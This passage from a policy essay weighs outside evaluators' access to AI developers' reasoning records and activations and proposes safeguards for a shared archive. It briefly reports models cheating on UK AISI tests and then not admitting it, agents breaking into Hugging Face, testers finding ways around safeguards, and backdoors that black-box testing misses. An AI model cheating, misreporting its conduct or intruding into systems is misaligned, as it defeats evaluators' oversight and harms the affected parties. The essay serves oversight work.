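Developers have both commercial and security reasons to keep their records secret. OpenAI let its own security testers read Astra's reasoning and its internal safeguard policies, and says this made it easier to find ways around the safeguards. An attacker with the same records would have the same advantage. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally pass on what they have learned, even if they leak no documents.

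Outside testing can go wrong in more immediate ways. OpenAI reports that on 28 July 2026, UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers during evaluations of OpenAI's models. The institute stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. The next day, the security company Irregular told OpenAI about an incident in its own tests. UK AISI has since published an update on its security changes and remaining work.

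These incidents are a good reason to check an evaluator's security before giving it a model that can attack computers. They are weaker evidence against letting evaluators read finished transcripts, which cannot attack anything by themselves. They also don't show that testing is safer inside the company, since OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face the same month.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that public release would also pressure developers to clean up the reasoning. Sharing the records with a small group of evaluators who have agreed not to publish excerpts without permission would create much less of this pressure.

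Outside researchers argue that a developer should not be the only judge of its own product. A company that controls all the evidence can report only its most favourable results, and nobody else can repeat the tests. Limited access also makes evaluators more likely to miss dangerous abilities, because no set of prompts can cover everything a user might type. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers. Better access can also help the developer, because evaluators with more time and context are less likely to overstate a risk.

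Asking a model what it did cannot replace examining the records. When UK AISI asked models whether they had cheated in its tests, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

The disagreement is largely about whether outsiders can study sensitive records without being able to take them away. Charnock and colleagues think that existing safeguards can probably make this safe enough, and that leading companies could reach their Level 2 now. They point to the controls that industries such as finance and medicine use for outside inspections. Those controls are evidence that confidential inspections can work, but a language model's records could help someone train a rival model, a risk that a bank's files don't pose. Some technical alternatives also need work. *Secure enclaves*, which let someone analyze data without seeing it, still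 require everyone involved to be online at once, and similar tools are too slow for the largest models.

The case for showing raw reasoning to vetted evaluators is still strong. OpenAI has already done so, and an evaluator who reads transcripts on the developer's machines would struggle to collect enough text to train a competing model. The case for sharing activations from closed models relies more on potential benefits, and a limited trial through a remote service would be a sensible test.

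### Safeguards for a shared archive

The archive should encrypt reasoning, activations and probe scores under different keys, so that permission to read one does not give access to the others. Each evaluator should have a temporary account limited to the records for one project. The person who approves access should not also control the keys. Withdrawing a key does not erase files already downloaded, so evaluators should analyse the most sensitive records on the archive's own machines.

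The archive should log who opened each record, when, and what they copied. Someone other than the archive's administrators should keep these logs. Large or unusual transfers should trigger an alarm, as they did at UK AISI in July. The logs can reveal what an evaluator is investigating, so the developer under investigation should not be able to read all of them during the inquiry.

**Secret scanning.** Before sharing a transcript, the archive should search it for passwords and access tokens. Scanning software looks for strings in known formats and for strings that look random. One measure of randomness is the entropy of a string's characters, where $p_c$ is the share of the string made up of character $c$:

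$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

The word "password" scores 2.75 bits per character, and a 16-character key with no repeated characters scores 4. The measure misses passwords made of ordinary words and flags harmless strings such as file fingerprints, so a person needs to check samples of both flagged and unflagged text. The scanner should also decode common encodings, because an agent may have encoded a secret before writing it.

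If the archive stores token numbers as well as readable text, the software has to redact secrets from both, since anyone can turn the numbers back into text. It also has to withhold any activations from the point where the secret appears onward. It should keep the original in a sealed copy for later recomputation. The owner of any password found in the records should cancel it, in case someone has already seen it.

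Everyone with access should agree in writing not to train models on the archive. If the developer trains on it, the training pressure can make the model's reasoning less informative. Outsiders could use it to train models that imitate the developer's. Training on old transcripts can also compromise future tests, because the model may have already seen the questions and answers. UK AISI warns that Astra's maths result may be too high because of such contamination.

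The archive can support the agreement by placing a unique random string in each recipient's copy. A developer can search its training data for these strings and remove any files that contain them. If a finished model can complete one of the strings, it almost certainly trained on that copy or on text taken from it. Someone who copies the archive deliberately can delete the strings, so the strings are much better at detecting accidental use than deliberate theft.
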